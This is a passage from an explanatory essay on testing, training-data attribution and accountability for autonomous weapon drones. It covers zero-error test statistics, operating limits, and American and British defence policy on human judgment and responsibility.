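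Real networks are harder to analyse than this example. Basu, Pope and Feizi (2021), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, found that the estimates were fairly accurate for shallow networks but often wrong for deeper ones. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, report that a newer method gives nearly optimal estimates of the effect of removing training examples, whereas estimates from earlier methods often correlated only weakly with the true effects. Neither study involved weapons. The newer method follows the influence of each example through the whole training run, so the contractor using it would need to preserve the code, the data and the random settings.

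Attribution is still useful for deciding where to look. An investigator could take the 50 marks with the highest estimated influence, retrain the model without them to check the estimate, and show the marked scenes to a new panel of officers. If the panel disagreed with most of the marks, she would have good reason to question the people who made them.

### What 3,000 clean trials tell the commander

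The commander needs to know before the mission how often the drone attacks harmless vehicles. Suppose testers show it 3,000 independently chosen harmless vehicles and it fires at none. If its true error rate were 0.1 per cent, the chance of this result would be 0.999 to the power of 3,000, or about 5 per cent. The testers can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below about 0.1 per cent. When a test produces no errors, dividing 3 by the number of trials gives this upper limit approximately.

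This result is useful because a drone that attacked even one harmless vehicle in 200 would almost certainly have failed the test. But the figure is a rate per harmless vehicle, not per strike. If the drone met 1,000 harmless vehicles and five supply lorries in one week, and destroyed all five lorries, an error rate of 0.1 per cent would mean that it also hit one harmless vehicle on average. One strike in six would then be wrong. The true error rate may be much lower, but the test can't establish that.

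The commander should also ask what the 3,000 vehicles were. If only 30 were farm lorries parked at night, the clean result shows only that the error rate for such lorries is likely to be below about 9.5 per cent. A drone that attacked one in twenty of them would pass all 30 trials about a fifth of the time. And if the testers filmed 60 vehicles 50 times each, the 3,000 trials may give little more information than 60 would, in which case the upper limit on the overall error rate would be about 5 per cent.

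Failed tests matter too. Suppose the contractor keeps adjusting the drone, testing it on 3,000 new vehicles each time, until it makes no errors in a test. Even if the adjustments leave the error rate at 0.1 per cent, the drone has a better than even chance of passing within 14 attempts. It will then look safer than it is to a commander who sees only the last report.

These test results are different from the confidence that the machine reports. Devitt describes a sensor that is 95 per cent confident it has detected an enemy truck. That figure may be reliable in familiar conditions, but the enemy could have set up cardboard wheels to fool the sensor. Similarly, the commander can't use the 3,000 trials to determine whether the drone will spare this particular lorry, or to predict reliably how it will behave in a region unlike the one the testers used. A drone that never fired would also pass,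 so the testers need to include real targets.

### Limits that match the data

Since test results hold only for similar conditions, the ministry could restrict the drone to the places, hours, seasons and vehicle types that the training and test scenes covered. Software could prevent it from arming outside those limits. A commander who overrode the limits would answer for doing so, as would an official who had set them too widely.

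In the lorry case, such a limit would have kept the drone out of the commander's region until someone had tested it there. Retraining it on local recordings would then require another weapons review. Commanders who need the drone urgently will object to the delay, and some exceptions may be justified, but a named officer should have to sign each one.

Maps and clocks can't show every relevant difference. If the operators' brigade worked under a night curfew, the drone may be safe only where there is a curfew too. The ministry could make that a written condition for the commander's staff to check before each mission, but this works only for conditions that someone has noticed.

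### American and British policy

The Pentagon's main policy on these weapons, Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Department of Defense, 2023), requires realistic testing and limits engagements to a time and area consistent with the commander's intentions. These requirements resemble the limits above, but the directive doesn't require a record of whose judgements trained a weapon. Garamone (2023) explains in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* that people who authorise, direct or operate these weapons must do so with appropriate care and in accordance with the law of war. The weapons must also allow "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase with no agreed definition. Just Security reports that in 2016 the United States called the phrase deliberately flexible, because the right level depends on the situation.

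The 2023 version was still the latest in March 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum in June ordered an update within 90 days and annual reviews after that. The deadline passed in early September, but no new version appears to be public. The memorandum makes commanders personally accountable for certain obligations, according to Small Wars Journal (2026), but these concern censorship, ideological bias and unauthorised surveillance, not what a weapon has learned to attack.

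American targeting doctrine may also be moving towards less direct control. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* describes an unpublished April 2026 revision in which AI is expected to initiate actions while people monitor it. It calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" but doesn't provide them. A Pentagon official said in response that the department always keeps a human in the loop for critical operational decisions.

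British policy gives the commander a clearer reason to refuse the drone. Under its "Responsibility" principle, the Ministry of Defence must define who is responsible for each part of an AI system throughout its life, including "redeployment in new contexts". The *duty holder* should accept responsibility only if satisfied that they can exercise control in proportion to the risks. Sending the drone to a different brigade in a new region is a redeployment, so a commander without local test results could reasonably decline it. But the principle doesn't specify how many tests are enough, and a commander might find it hard to refuse during an offensive.

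### Box-ticking and blame

Paperwork can make a weapon look controlled when it isn't. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) covers a survey by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The office asked officials on ten military AI projects how they followed the Pentagon's six tenets for responsible AI. Most had taken at least initial steps, but four said their project's requirements weren't aligned with the tenets, and three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. The tenets come from a memo and aren't binding, and some projects were at an early stage. The survey is therefore better evidence of neglect than of false assurances.

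The best way to make training answerable is to have people sign for things that someone else can check. Before a commander signs for the drone, testers could show them 20 new scenes and ask them to predict what the drone will do in each. A commander who gets only 11 right doesn't understand the weapon well enough to sign. An independent office could also repeat the contractor's tests on scenes the contractor had never seen.

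That takes staff, however. According to Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*, in 2025 Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's independent test office cut from 126 authorised civilian posts to 30, although staffing has partly recovered. Outsiders can't easily make up for missing staff. For example, in DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023), a Pentagon spokesperson declined to discuss the review of any particular weapon.

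The other objection is that detailed records expose junior staff. An inquiry could take only minutes to find the operator who approved a dozen parked lorries, while the decision to use the drone in an untested region might be spread over several meetings. Devitt calls a soldier caught in such a moral crumple zone a "cooked apple".

An army can reduce this danger by asking people to sign only for what they can check and have the authority to refuse. An operator can sign for her own marks, but only someone who can reject the drone should sign for how it behaves. The army could also store operators' names separately and release them to an investigator only if there is evidence of carelessness or bad faith, such as 500 approvals in twenty minutes. This would protect an operator who marked her scenes honestly, although the driver's family might suspect the army of hiding her.
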